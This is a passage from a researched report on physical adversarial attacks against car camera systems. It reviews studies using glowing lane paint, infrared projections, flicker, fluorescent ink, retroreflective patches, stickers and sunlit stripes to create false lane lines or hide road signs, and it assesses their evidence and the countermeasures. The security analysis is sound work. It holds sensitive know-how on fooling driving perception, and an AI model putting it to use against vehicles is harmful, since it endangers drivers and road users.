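A camera on a moving car also collects little light from the line. Suppose it has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, pixels 3 micrometres wide and an f/2 lens, and exposes each frame for a thirtieth of a second. A line at 0.027 cd/m² then sends about eight photons to each pixel it fills, with a random variation of about three. The road beyond 100 metres fits into the top 13 rows of road in the image, where the line tapers from 1.5 pixels wide to nothing. That part of the line therefore covers about ten pixels and delivers fewer than 80 photons per frame.

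Closer to the car, the line fills more pixels, but the asphalt is also brighter. At 30 metres, the road alone sends each pixel about 50 photons, with a random variation of seven, so the glow's eight extra photons barely exceed that variation. A detector could still find the line by averaging over many pixels. The eye can also find it, with a visibility level of about 5 at that distance.

A driver's eye is at least as well equipped as the camera to detect the glow. That camera's lens opening would be 1.5 mm wide, while a driver's pupil in dim light is perhaps 5 mm wide and admits about eleven times as much light. The retina uses a smaller share of that light than a good sensor does, but it adds up light over roughly a tenth of a second, three times the camera's exposure. These rough estimates would change with a larger lens or a better sensor, but they give no reason to expect a moving camera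 to detect a green glow that a driver cannot see.

Photographs can make glowing roads look brighter than they would to a car's camera. A photographer with a tripod can hold the shutter open for three seconds and collect 90 times as much light as a video frame does, but a car's camera has to deliver the next frame almost at once.

The driver's view and the camera's image probably differ more in colour. Rods cannot distinguish colours, and as Laser Focus World's *Persistent phosphors are seen in a new light* explains, a mixture of phosphors that looks white when bright may look a different colour when dim. A faint green line could therefore look pale grey to a driver, much like worn paint, while the camera still records some green. The driver would then see the line but not recognise it as luminescent.

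The measurements show only that the common pigment is bright enough for a driver to see on a dark road in the first hours of the night. The claims that it stays visible in the small hours and that glare hides it are inferred from a formula. A marking that only a camera could see would need another light source, such as an infrared lamp, or a fluorescent ink that shows only under a particular lamp.

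### Glowing roads in practice

The Autopian's *Why Lane Markings Disappear In The Rain* describes the results of several public trials of phosphorescent lines. In 2014 the Netherlands tried them on a stretch of the N329 highway, hoping they would glow for eight hours each night. Within weeks, heavy rain had sharply reduced the glow. Some drivers switched off their headlamps to see the glow, which suggests it was visible in the dark but much less impressive with the lights on.

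The Australian state of Victoria tested luminescent lines on five rural roads in a trial widely reported in 2022. An independent evaluation found "insufficient road safety benefits" to justify more of them. The state's transport department thought they might be more useful where there are no headlamps or street lights, such as on paths shared by cyclists and pedestrians. That agrees with the calculation above, but the trial is only indirect evidence about brightness, because the department's summary contains no luminance measurements and a line can be visible without preventing crashes. The department also said that the evaluation did not cover tight, slow bends.

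New South Wales has since begun a trial on such a bend, a hairpin on a mountain road south of Sydney with a record of near misses at night. In one of the trial's publicity photographs, the glow disappears where a motorcycle's headlight falls on the line. The photograph is better evidence about cameras than about drivers, because an exposure that suits a bright headlight leaves a faint glow too dark to record. A car's camera has the same limitation unless it combines long and short exposures.

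Durability has been as much of a problem as brightness. Malaysia laid about 500 metres of glowing line in 2023, at 19 times the cost of ordinary paint, and site reports said it faded or wore away within weeks. In Utah, researchers developed a polymer coating to keep water from washing out the elements that make the pigment glow, but the state never used the paint widely. A line painted as an attack would presumably suffer the same wear, though it might need to last only one night.

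A newer Dutch trial avoids the fading. At the Automotive Campus in Helmond, the start-up Luxene has installed about 50 metres of line containing optical fibres. According to Vels (2026), in *Startup makes road markings glow. ‘Crucial during a rainstorm’*, a laser beside the road feeds light into the fibres, and the line shines up through a transparent top layer. Because the line doesn't rely on stored energy, it could be as bright at dawn as at dusk. In April 2026 the company was still adjusting the intensity and colour, and its founder said it did not yet know what brightness would be comfortable for drivers.

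Luxene also intends its lines to help cameras. Juerss reports in *Dutch deep-tech company to replace street lights with glowing road markings* that the lines can serve as reference points for vehicles that struggle to recognise markings in the dark, but gives neither a luminance nor a detection rate to support this. Results from Helmond would be of little use for judging phosphorescent paint anyway, because a laser can keep a line far brighter than the pigment is after an hour.

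The usual European standard, EN 1436, *Road marking materials* (2018), would give a road authority little help in specifying a glowing line. It covers reflection in daylight and under street lamps, retroreflection in headlamp light, colour and skid resistance, but its published scope does not mention emitted light. In the United States, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Photopic Luminance of Photoluminescent (Phosphorescent) Markings* (2019) describes how to measure the glow, but only in units based on daylight vision. It expressly excludes the dim-light vision that a driver would use to see the line. *Forecasting the performance of luminescent road markings from laboratory measurements*, subtitled "Towards standardization", is part of continuing work on a common method.

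## Which other marks can a camera see and a driver miss?

Both a driver and a camera can see the green light from a phosphorescent line. Other attacks exploit differences between the human eye and a camera sensor. Many sensors respond to infrared light, which people cannot see, and many record an image row by row, which turns a rapid flicker into stripes. Researchers have also used marks that stay inconspicuous until a particular lamp shines on them, although the driver can then see them too.

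Most of this research concerns traffic signs. A sign-recognition system uses either a single network to find and classify signs, or one network to find a sign and another to classify the cropped image. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of images or trials in which the system misses the sign or assigns it the wrong class.

### Infrared light

Human vision fades out at wavelengths beyond about 700 nanometres, but a silicon sensor still responds at 1,000. Unless a filter in front of the sensor blocks this near-infrared light, the sensor records it as extra brightness, mostly in the red channel. Infrared light can therefore change an object's colours in the image without changing them for a person.

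In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a paper for the NDSS security symposium of February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs. They tried to make a network read a speed limit as lower, read it as higher, read a stop sign as a speed limit, give any wrong answer, or miss the sign. For each of these five goals, they tested ten patterns on a real sign under about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of a heavily overcast day. All ten worked in a basement, and at least eight worked in a parking lot.

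They then drove towards a sign from 30 metres away. The attacks succeeded in 80 to 99 per cent of frames at 10 km/h, depending on the goal, and in 84 to 98 per cent at 30 km/h. In one video of 163 frames, the network produced the attackers' chosen output in all but one, so comparing successive frames would probably not have corrected the error.

Most of these tests used a small hobbyist camera module without an infrared filter. Indoors, nine of ten patterns also worked on a second camera, a type that other researchers had used to study attacks on sign recognition. Both cameras fed the researchers' own networks, so the tests did not include any production car's recognition software.

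Bright daylight weakens the attack. In simulations with German signs, its success rate at turning a speed limit into the lowest one fell from 96 per cent at 10 lux to 5 per cent at 5,000 lux. Headlamps made no significant difference at distances of 4 to 9 metres, because regulations limit how much light a low beam may throw upwards. At 9 metres, a sign 2 metres high may receive only about 22 lux. That limit does not apply to light falling on the road, so a line there could receive about 100 lux at 10 metres, by the headlamp formula in the previous section. This is a tenth of the light in the parking lot, where most of the patterns still worked.

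The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter, and researchers disagree about how many cars have such cameras. Zimmer and colleagues state that most modern vehicles lack the filter because it costs money, weakens the camera in low light and hampers the detection of lane markings. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, a paper on fluorescent ink, argue that most commercial cameras have a filter, which would make infrared attacks easy to counter. They cite market reports and filter manufacturers, whose customers include makers of many other kinds of camera. The evidence from Zimmer and colleagues is more relevant because it comes from earlier vehicle research, patents and examples of automotive camera modules. But it is not a survey of cars on the road, so the share of vulnerable vehicles remains unknown.

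Ju, Woo and colleagues (2025) drew false lane lines with an infrared laser, as described in *Weaponizing Infrared Against Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, a two-page poster for the MobiSec conference. Some of the false lines extended or crossed a real line, and others lay between two real lines. In simulation, the segmentation network LaneNet detected both kinds as lane lines. LaneNet and the anchor-based LaneATT both did the same on a miniature track with a real laser and camera.

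This is direct evidence that two different designs of detector can detect a line of light as a lane line. The poster reports no success rates, number of trials or test of what people could see, and it proposes no countermeasure. The miniature track also makes the attack easier. If the track was a tenth of full size, a line on a real road would cover 100 times the area, and the same laser would light it a hundredth as brightly. Ju and colleagues plan to study angle and distance next, and to test curve-fitting detectors and real vehicles.

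### Flicker

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. If an LED flickers while the camera records a frame, some rows are exposed while it is on and others while it is off, which produces horizontal bands in the image. Most people see only a steady light when the LED flashes more than roughly 100 times a second. A lamp that flickers 1,000 times a second would put about 33 bright bands into an image that takes a thirtieth of a second to read out.

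*AdvLIM-LD* applied this effect to lane detection and tested a network from each of the four main designs: SCNN, LaneATT, the curve-fitting network LSTR and the keypoint network GANet. A flicker designed against one type still reduced accuracy on other types by an average of 55.37 per cent, so an attacker might succeed without knowing which type of detector a car uses. In physical experiments, the flicker reduced accuracy by more than 80 per cent on average for the networks it was designed to mislead.

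The abstract describes the bands as imperceptible but doesn't mention any test with observers or any countermeasure. It also doesn't give the ambient light or the camera's distance or speed in the physical experiments. Those conditions matter because the bands appear clearly only if each row's exposure is shorter than about one cycle of the flicker. With an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, every row would collect light from about 33 cycles of that 1,000-hertz lamp, and the bands would almost vanish.

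This attack works poorly on a dark road, where a camera needs long exposures, unless the LED itself makes the scene bright. Horizontal bands also look little like lane lines, which mostly run up the image, so they seem more likely to break up a real line than to create a false one.

Researchers are still developing attacks that exploit both differences between cameras and eyes. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attack traffic-sign classification by combining infrared light with persistence of vision, which makes rapid flashes merge into one picture.

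### Marks that appear only when lit

Fluorescent ink can be transparent until an ultraviolet lamp shines on it. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) used such ink on traffic signs in *The Fluorescent Veil*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. People cannot see the ultraviolet beam, but the ink has to emit visible light for a camera with an ordinary colour filter to record it, so people can see the marks too once the lamp is on.

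The experiments in the 2024 version took place on a closed road. The front camera of a Tesla Model Y filmed the signs, and the researchers ran the video through their own networks on a computer. The Tesla's own software was not part of the test. Success depended on both the ambient light and the goal, as these ranges across the networks show:

| Ambient light | Blank sign detected as a real one | Real sign missed | Real sign given the wrong class |
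|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98–99% | 88–92% | 99–100% |
| 1,000 lux | 88–95% | 65–69% | 92–94% |
| 3,000 lux | 83–90% | 26–31% | 75–84% |

The paper's headline figure of 98.31 per cent "in low-light conditions" comes from tests at 200 lux, which is more than 600 times the light of a full moon and far brighter than a dark road. At every light level, the ink was better at creating a false sign than at hiding a real one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that detectors respond readily to outlines on a blank sign but are harder to disrupt when a real sign is already there.

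The test car went no faster than 15 km/h, and at that speed the attack succeeded 77 to 97 per cent of the time. The longest distance tested was 20 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about a second and a half. One simple network was wrong more than 91 per cent of the time at every distance, while another's error rate fell to between 70 and 77 per cent at 20 metres.

The evidence about what drivers see is much weaker. According to captions on the demonstration page for *The Fluorescent Veil*, the driver's naked eye detects no anomaly, even when the lamp is on and the network mistakes a blank sign for a stop sign. Where the network misses a stop sign, the caption says only that the driver can still read "STOP". A driver who can read the sign may still notice that it glows. The unlit ink also became slightly visible over five days, although Yuan and colleagues maintain that people in passing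 cars would not notice.

Retroreflective patches need no roadside lamp because the victim's headlamps light them. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) put such patches on signs. The patches matched the signs' colour by day but looked different in headlamp light. Little of the reflected light reaches pedestrians or oncoming drivers, but the victim sits close enough to the headlamps to see it. The patches therefore have to look harmless.

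Fifty participants rated how natural the signs looked on a five-point scale, where a lower score meant more natural. Patched signs averaged 2.04 and unmodified ones 1.81, while earlier patch attacks scored at least 3.69. The ratings covered day and night views, including some with the patch active. Of these studies, only this one measured how people responded, but the ratings don't measure how many drivers would notice something wrong while approaching a sign at speed.

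Tsuruoka and colleagues also tested patches of random size and position as a control, which helps to separate the effect of the material from that of the design. In simulation, these patches succeeded at most 24 per cent of the time, whereas optimised patches often reached 100 per cent. Even optimised patches could fail, depending on the detector's training images. The detector Faster R-CNN missed or misread the stop sign in 90 to 100 per cent of attacks after training on one set of sign images, but in only 0 to 5 per cent after training on another.

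The simulation had to reproduce the colour of the reflected light, because a crude simulation can underestimate an attack as well as exaggerate it. With the cheapest material, patches designed as if it reflected pure white succeeded 25 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for patches designed using its measured properties.

Outdoors, the success rate of the patches on a stop sign rose as the light faded, from 41.5 per cent at 1,170 lux to 100 per cent at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. The researchers then drove towards signs at 5, 15 and 25 km/h. The paper's headline success rate of at least 93.4 per cent beyond 35 metres holds for every test at 5 km/h, but at 25 km/h one network's error rate on the stop sign was 87 per cent at 40 to 45 metres. That error rate fell to 28 per cent at 15 to 20 metres, so the network often recognised the sign as the car got closer, though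 perhaps too late for a gentle stop.

The most realistic test in any of these studies used the built-in sign recognition of two 2024 cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note. Each approached a 30 km/h sign 20 times at 5 km/h, with and without the patch. The patch raised the Toyota's failure rate from 5 to 60 per cent and the Nissan's from 10 to 75. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the failure rates with the patch are wide, about 39 to 78 per cent for the Toyota and 53 to 89 for the Nissan by Wilson's method. Even the lower ends are far above the failure rates without the patch.

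### The countermeasures

Yuan and colleagues tested five general defences against adversarial images on the fluorescent-ink attack, including smoothing the image, resizing it at random and adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than 2.44 percentage points. Defensive dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, lowered it most, but it left every network less than 60 per cent accurate on normal signs, too inaccurate for use in a car.

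Smoothing and adversarial training worked somewhat better against the infrared patterns, cutting the attacks' success rate in simulation from 95 per cent to between 62 and 68 per cent. PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of an image in turn and checks whether the classification changes, failed against the retroreflective patches. It also made recognition of unaltered signs much less accurate, because covering one digit of a speed limit can make the sign ambiguous.

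Zimmer and colleagues therefore designed a defence specific to their own attack. Their patterns break a sign into many small pieces, so they counted the shapes in each sign with Segment Anything, a general image-segmentation model. In still images, they rejected any sign with more than 22 shapes, which achieved an F1 score of 99 per cent and missed about 2 per cent of attacks. From a moving car, the threshold had to be 9, the F1 score fell to 85 per cent and the defence missed about a quarter of attacks. They chose the thresholds using images from the same experiments, so performance on new roads could be worse. Counting shapes would probably not reveal a false lane line, since a plain stripe adds only one shape to a road scene that already contains many.

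Tsuruoka and colleagues put one polarising filter on the headlamp and another, turned at right angles, on the camera. A retroreflective patch mostly preserves the polarisation of the headlight, so the camera's filter blocks its reflection. An ordinary surface scatters the light and scrambles its polarisation, so part of it still gets through. At 15 metres, the filters stopped every attack on the stop sign. For the speed-limit sign, they stopped every attack on the single-stage system, but 25 per cent of attacks on the two-stage system still succeeded. Recognition of unaltered signs stayed at 100 per cent. The researchers did not test patches designed to defeat the filters.

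On a road, the same filters could make lane detection worse, because patches that contained glass beads turned dark in the filtered images, and ordinary lane paint also contains glass beads. Road paint scatters light more than the reflective backing of sign sheeting does, so a painted line might darken less, but it could still lose some of its contrast with the asphalt.

A luminescent line would lose less light to the filters than its surroundings. Its glow is largely unpolarised and never passes through the headlamp's filter, so an ideal camera filter would halve it. Headlight scattered by the asphalt would pass through both filters and fall to a quarter. In the previous section's example at 100 metres, the contrast of an hour-old glow in the beam would rise from about 7 to 13. The defence could therefore make a false glowing line stand out more while weakening the real one.

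Yuan and colleagues suggest high-definition maps as a remedy, because signs rarely move and fluorescent ink cannot alter a map. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that a car would still need its sensors when the map was out of date.

### What carries over to glowing lane paint

The success rates for attacks on signs do not carry over to lane detection. An attack on a sign classifier succeeds by changing the single label it gives a small object. A lane detector outputs positions, so the effect of an error depends on how far the detected line moves and for how long.

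Phosphorescent paint also can't be expected to match the brightness of fluorescent ink. The ink worked at 200 lux only because a lamp kept supplying it with energy. At 200 lux, asphalt has a luminance of roughly 10 to 20 cd/m², by the coefficients in the previous section. The phosphorescent pellet reached only about 1 cd/m² at its brightest, so it would add at most a tenth to the asphalt's luminance, and about a hundredth an hour later.

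Fluorescent paint on a road would need a similar lamp for a similar effect, and a lane line is much harder to light than a sign. A line 150 mm wide and 20 metres long has about eight times the area of the sign in the main distance tests, and its far end could be many metres from the lamp. Yuan and colleagues attribute the ink's short range to air absorbing and scattering ultraviolet light. Over a few metres, the spread of the beam probably matters more, and it would affect a long line even more strongly. Headlamps emit some blue light that could excite certain fluorescent paints, but the glow would spread in all directions, whereas a beaded line reflects light back towards the car.

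Infrared filters let green light through, so fitting them to every car would stop infrared lines but not phosphorescent ones.

The lane experiments by Ju and colleagues are the most relevant to glowing paint, because both attacks rely on a detector accepting a stripe of light as a marking. The experiments support the idea that a stripe can pass as a lane line without the texture of paint, but they provide little evidence about whether a faint green stripe would pass beside a bright, beaded one. Phosphorescent paint does not flicker, so the flicker results are relevant only because they suggest that a single attack can affect several detector designs.

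Like the retroreflective patches, glowing paint doesn't need anyone nearby to operate it. The table's row for luminescent markings describes the study by Mitra and colleagues, on the assumption that the paint is phosphorescent.

| Attack | Energy source | Equipment on site during the attack? | Visibility to people, and how researchers tested it | Target | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
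| Luminescent marking (Mitra and colleagues) | Stored daylight or lamplight | No | Visible for the first hours of a dark night, by calculation; no observer test in the abstract | Lane | Device running openpilot, setting not described in the abstract |
| Fluorescent ink (Yuan and colleagues) | Ultraviolet lamp | Yes, by the road or in a nearby car | Nearly transparent when unlit, visible glow when lit; researchers' own assertion that drivers notice nothing | Sign | Video from a Tesla camera at up to 15 km/h, judged by research networks |
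| Retroreflective patch (Tsuruoka and colleagues) | The victim's headlamps | No | Visible, but rated almost as natural as an unaltered sign by 50 participants | Sign | Built-in recognition in two production cars at 5 km/h |
| Infrared pattern (Zimmer and colleagues) | Infrared lamp | Yes | Invisible according to the limits of human vision; no observer test | Sign | Unfiltered camera in a car at up to 30 km/h, judged by research networks |
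| Infrared line (Ju and colleagues) | Infrared laser | Yes | Invisible according to the limits of human vision; no observer test | Lane | Miniature track |
| LED flicker (*AdvLIM-LD*) | Flickering LED | Yes | Described as imperceptible; no observer test in the abstract | Lane | Physical experiment, setting not described in the abstract |

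## Why does a lane detector accept a false line?

In laser experiments by Ju and colleagues, two lane detectors identified a stripe of light as a lane line. Their training had not taught them that lane lines are made of paint, so any feature shared by most painted lines in the training images could become a cue.

### The cues a detector learns

A painted line is usually brighter than the asphalt, narrow compared with the lane, and either continuous or evenly broken. In the camera image, it converges with the other lines towards a vanishing point on the horizon. Before neural networks, engineers programmed these cues by hand. Their software searched for sharp changes in brightness and fitted curves to them, and *LaneNet* (2018) cites several methods that also used the vanishing point.

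A simple filter of this kind compares the brightness of a narrow strip with that of the road on either side:

response = centre − (left + right) / 2

A filter that subtracts the asphalt's brightness from the line's gives a response of 100 if the line has a pixel value of 120 and the asphalt 20. A fainter stripe with a value of 70 gives 50. The response is the same whether the brightness comes from paint, sunlight or a phosphorescent pigment. The early layers of a neural network often learn similar filters, although later layers combine their outputs with information from the rest of the scene.

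Researchers can look for the cues a network has learned by mapping which parts of an image activate it most. *VisualBackProp* (2016) did this for a network that had learned to steer from camera images and steering-wheel angles, without any annotated lane lines. The network still responded mainly to lane markings, but not to horizontal ones, which do not help with steering. On a road crossed by shadows, it responded to markings only in the gaps between the shadows. When the left marking ended, it switched to the right one, and in another scene it responded to other cars instead of markings.

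*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) found that PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, used cues much like a human driver's. The method averages the activity in each layer, enlarges the top layer's map to fit the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the original image, so an area stands out only if it is active in every layer. However, high activity does not prove that an area determined the steering. PilotNet outputs a steering angle instead of lane positions, so it resembles recent versions of openpilot more than a conventional lane detector.

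*Cyclops* (2026) gives more direct evidence about brightness. It compares three copies of the detector LaneATT, trained separately on camera images, lidar intensity images and artificially coloured lidar images. A lidar sensor emits laser pulses and records how strongly each surface returns them. The intensity images contain no colour and barely depend on the surrounding light, yet the copy trained on them was 93.3 to 96.1 per cent accurate in all lighting conditions. The camera copy was 96.5 per cent accurate in bright light but only 71.2 per cent in near darkness.

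*Cyclops* concludes that reflectance is the dominant cue, but its result shows only that a difference in reflectance, together with the shape of the line, is enough to find most lines. A network trained on colour images may still use colour.

A detector can also use the surroundings. *SUPER* (2020) infers lanes from kerbs, vehicles and street layout as well as markings. These cues could count against a stripe that leads into a wall, but they would support one that runs parallel to the kerb.

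### How a true line can disappear

The same cues explain why a detector can miss a real line. In the earlier example, the line has a luminance of 0.6 cd/m² and the asphalt 0.1 cd/m². If a pattern darkens half of the line's surface to the level of the asphalt, the camera blurs the pattern far from the car, and the line averages 0.35 cd/m². This lowers the ratio between line and road from 6 to 3.5. Close to the car, the bright parts keep their contrast, but the line's edges break into short pieces.

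If a detector is already uncertain, a small loss of contrast can remove a whole line from its output. With SCNN's threshold of 0.5, a drop in the score from 0.55 to 0.45 is enough. The altered textures in Mitra and colleagues' attack may have worked this way, although their abstract does not explain why the networks failed.

### Stickers and a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests of both failures on a Tesla Model S. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues studied false lines on the same model more systematically. Both studies used software from 2018, so their results do not describe Tesla's current cars.

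Autopilot's code was not public, so the team first had to find out what its lane-detection network received and produced. They reverse-engineered the car's software and searched the graphics processor's memory for the camera image and the network's output, a map of the detected lane lines. They had worked out the expected size of each. The finished map could have appeared after any of 75 steps in the program, so they saved the data after each step until they found an output that showed lane lines.

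They could then give the network an altered image and read its output. This was a black-box attack, but it still required a car of the same model and considerable expertise.

The Keen team tried to hide a line by altering the area around it in the camera image. Heavy changes made the line disappear from the output, but lighter ones had almost no effect. Patches on a real road also hid a line, but the team expected a driver to notice even the smallest change that worked. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

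Creating a false line was much easier. Three small squares in a camera image were enough for the network to report a line with high confidence. The two results may be connected, since a network that can continue a worn line across its gaps needs little evidence to report a line.

Jing and colleagues searched for the least noticeable marks that would still produce a false line. They described each candidate by eight numbers, including its size, position, angle and brightness, and used the geometry of the camera to draw it into the image. The score for each candidate was

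S = V_lane / V_mark

where V_lane is the sum of the network's output values along the false line, and V_mark is the total brightness added to the image. A high score meant a strong false line from a faint mark. V_mark is only a rough substitute for what a driver would notice, because it takes no account of how human vision works.

Particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidates move at once towards the best solutions found so far, was the best of five search methods. Across five scenes, including an underground garage, the best marks were long and narrow. They raised the pixel values by only 7 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 255, and marks on clean or dark ground generally needed less extra brightness than marks on dirty ground. Scores fell as the marks turned away from the direction of travel. These results fit the learned cues. But the network had not detected a line on the side where the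 team added the mark in any of the five original images, so the false line had no detected line to compete with.

In the second stage, the team put white stickers on a road and drove towards them. The network detected the false line in both bright and dark conditions. With two stickers, its response at distances of 7 metres or more was stronger in the dark. These results are evidence that the weakness does not depend on daylight, but the stickers reflected light and did not glow.

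The final test took place at a crossroads, where the true lane lines stopped. With automatic steering on and an average speed above 40 km/h, the car followed the false line 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues calculated that this took 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver needs to react to something unexpected. The 0.918-second figure is implausible because a car travelling straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to move that far, more than ordinary tyres can provide. A driver therefore probably had longer to react.

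In its reply, Tesla confirmed that the stickers could change the car's behaviour but stressed that drivers must pay full attention while the system is on. It did not mention a plan to fix the problem.

### The Negative Shadow study

A bright stripe can appear on a road without a physical mark. In *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, Mohajer Ansari, Salarpour and colleagues (2024) used sunlight that passed through openings in a roadside canopy and formed bright stripes within its shadow. The researchers call these stripes negative shadows. This is the same study as the user test mentioned earlier, and the details here come from the paper's latest version.

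Mohajer Ansari and colleagues attribute the attack's success to "intensity bias". *Mitigating Intensity Bias in Shadow Detection via Feature Decomposition and Reweighting* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for networks that find shadows in photographs. Those networks relied so heavily on brightness that they misclassified dark surfaces outside shadows and relatively bright areas inside them. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues argue that lane detection inherits this bias when software removes shadows from the image before looking for lines.

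They use a standard model of a shadow:

I = A × L × R

I is the brightness of a point in the image, L the light that would fall on it without a shadow, R the share of light the surface reflects, and A the fraction of the light that remains in the shadow. The software removes the shadow by estimating A and dividing I by it.

However, perfect shadow removal would defeat the attack. If L is 1, R is 0.1 and A is 0.2, the shaded asphalt has a brightness of 0.02 and the sunlit stripe 0.1. Dividing the shaded value by A gives 0.1, the same as the stripe, so the stripe disappears. None of the four detector designs described earlier needs a shadow-removal step, so a simpler explanation is that the networks had learned to treat a bright stripe on a dark road as a line.

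The study tested three detectors. CLRerNet is anchor-based, while HybridNets and TwinLiteNet are segmentation networks that also find the drivable area. A genetic algorithm created stripes, kept the half that misled the detectors best, and made new stripes by combining and altering those. Each stripe's score gave equal weight to how much of it the detectors marked as a line and how many of the three detectors it misled. Like the search by Jing and colleagues, the algorithm needed only the detectors' output.

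All three detectors accepted long stripes that were about as wide as a real line and nearly parallel to it. Short or narrow stripes often failed to fool the detectors when they were only slightly brighter than the road. HybridNets was vulnerable at fewer positions than the other two.

The best evidence about the mechanism comes from a test of 2,000 stripes at the highest brightness setting. TwinLiteNet detected a false line in 403 cases, CLRerNet in 263 and HybridNets in 211. In each of these cases, the researchers then reduced the stripe's contrast without changing the rest of the image. As a control, they made the same adjustment to another patch of road.

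| | Stripes that misled the detector | False line gone after lowering the stripe's contrast | False line gone after adjusting another patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinLiteNet | 20% | 99.3% | 18.1% |
| CLRerNet | 13% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| HybridNets | 11% | 99.1% | 4.3% |

This is strong evidence that contrast caused the false detections. It does not show that shadow removal contributed, and Mohajer Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not isolate such a step.

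### From the simulator to a real car

The researchers next connected openpilot 0.9.5 to CARLA, a driving simulator. They tried to make the car miss a left turn, drift into oncoming traffic or leave the road, at speeds from 10 to 60 mph. A single stripe did not cause a safety violation in any of these scenarios, even when the software detected it as a line. The car followed the real line or the kerb until the researchers added a second stripe, which gave the false lane two sides.

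With two stripes, the attack reached success rates of up to 100 per cent in the first two scenarios. For the longest stripes, the average across all three scenarios was 93.33 per cent. This equals 14 successes out of 15, and there are 15 combinations of scenario and speed, so the figure probably counts one outcome for each combination. The average is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the off-road scenario as low-risk except at 35 and 60 mph. These percentages are not rates over many repeated drives.

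For the miniature test, the team used magnets to pull a device running openpilot along a model road. The software first detected the true lines, then one stripe, and finally both stripes as the sides of the lane. This error began after the device had moved 63.5 cm at 40 lux but 10.16 cm at 757 lux, so a brighter stripe misled the software sooner. The magnets controlled the device's path, so the test did not show whether the software would have steered off course. The model was also about one-eighth of full size in width but one-thirtieth in length, which distorts the perspective that a detector relies on.

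The test with a real car did include steering. A 2022 Honda Civic with openpilot started between two true lines in a controlled area, moved into the false lane and hit cardboard barriers. This shows that sunlight alone can cause a car to steer into a false lane, at least in a favourable setting. The true lines were only 1.6 metres apart, which is less than the width of the car and less than half that of a normal lane, and this may have made the false lane easier to accept.

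The attack also needs direct sun from a suitable angle. In weather records from five American cities, these conditions typically occurred in 2 to 17 per cent of daylight periods, depending on the city and the height of the canopy.

### What the 83.6 per cent means

According to the abstract, 83.6 per cent of participants did not notice the attack. The 60 participants watched recorded driving videos and pressed a key when something seemed wrong. The researchers had told them the study was about weather conditions. All had driving licences, but 88 per cent were under 28.

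Participants missed the attack 85 per cent of the time in wet conditions and 80 per cent in clear ones, an average of 82.5 per cent. The study reports a rate of 86 per cent for the clear-weather control, which had no attack. It defines this rate as the share of trials in which participants mistook normal conditions for an attack, so they had difficulty telling the two apart. The false-alarm rate would be 14 per cent only if the figure instead counted trials without an alarm. The average of all three figures is 83.67 per cent, so the headline number may include the control trials, which had no attack to detect.

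The wet scene also had an overcast sky, under which sunlight would not normally form sharp stripes. In both scenes, CARLA's built-in driver controlled the car, and it normally follows the simulator's map instead of camera images. Participants therefore probably saw strange stripes but not a car following those stripes. The study provides only weak evidence that people overlook the stripes, and even less evidence about whether a driver would react once the car began to swerve.

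### Would intensity bias cause errors on glowing lines?

None of these studies tested a luminescent marking, so the answer has to be an inference. In the broad sense of a preference for bright stripes on dark roads, intensity bias should also apply to glowing lines. The shadow-removal version gives a similar prediction, because emitted light adds a term to the model:

I = A × L × R + E

The glow, E, does not depend on the light falling on the road, so shadow removal cannot eliminate it by correcting for A. Software designed only for reflected light would treat the glow as a more reflective surface. In the earlier example, asphalt 100 metres away in the headlamp beam has a luminance of 0.015 cd/m², and an hour-old glow adds 0.1. The line then appears about 7.7 times as reflective as the asphalt, compared with ten times for a beaded line.

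The contrast of a glowing line also overlaps with the range in the shadow study. If the shaded asphalt had a lightness of 30 on the study's 100-point scale, the stripes had contrasts of roughly 0.4 to 3.5, as defined in the earlier tables. After an hour, a glowing line has a contrast of 0.6 at 30 metres and 6.7 at 100 metres. After four hours, those values fall to 0.16 and 1.8. If intensity bias causes the errors, they should therefore be rare close to the car late at night, and more common farther away or soon after dark.

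A beaded line or a sunlit stripe has about the same contrast along its whole length. Because a glowing line's light does not come from the headlamps, it stands out most near the horizon and least near the car. A detector might reject this unusual pattern or extend the distant part of the line towards the car.

Each pixel collects far fewer photons at night, so noise makes the comparison with daylight less favourable. For the camera in the earlier example, the road at 30 metres provides about 50 photons per pixel and an hour-old glow adds about 30. The total of 80 varies by about nine photons, so the glow is visible but its edges are rough. A four-hour-old glow barely exceeds the noise. Noise could make a false glowing line harder to detect, but could also hide a real one whose texture someone had altered.

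Colour is the least certain factor. In the digital tests, Mohajer Ansari and colleagues raised the lightness of the road and left its colour unchanged, so their results don't show how a detector would respond to a green stripe. The lidar results show that a detector can find lines without colour, and a network that had learned to ignore colour would treat green light much like white. A network that relies on lines being white or yellow might reject the stripe. Researchers could test this by changing a stripe's colour while keeping its lightness the same. The outcome would depend partly on whether the training images included any glowing lines.

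On most marked roads, a false glowing line would also have to compete with real lines that are much brighter near the car. The Tesla stickers worked where the network had detected no line, and a single sunlit stripe did not steer the simulated car off course.

Intensity bias also explains false lines better than it explains the failure that Mitra and colleagues most likely observed. Their attack altered the texture of the markers, and a detector that prefers bright stripes should find a glowing line more easily unless the new texture dims it or breaks it up.

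## What must happen for a false line to steer a car out of its lane?

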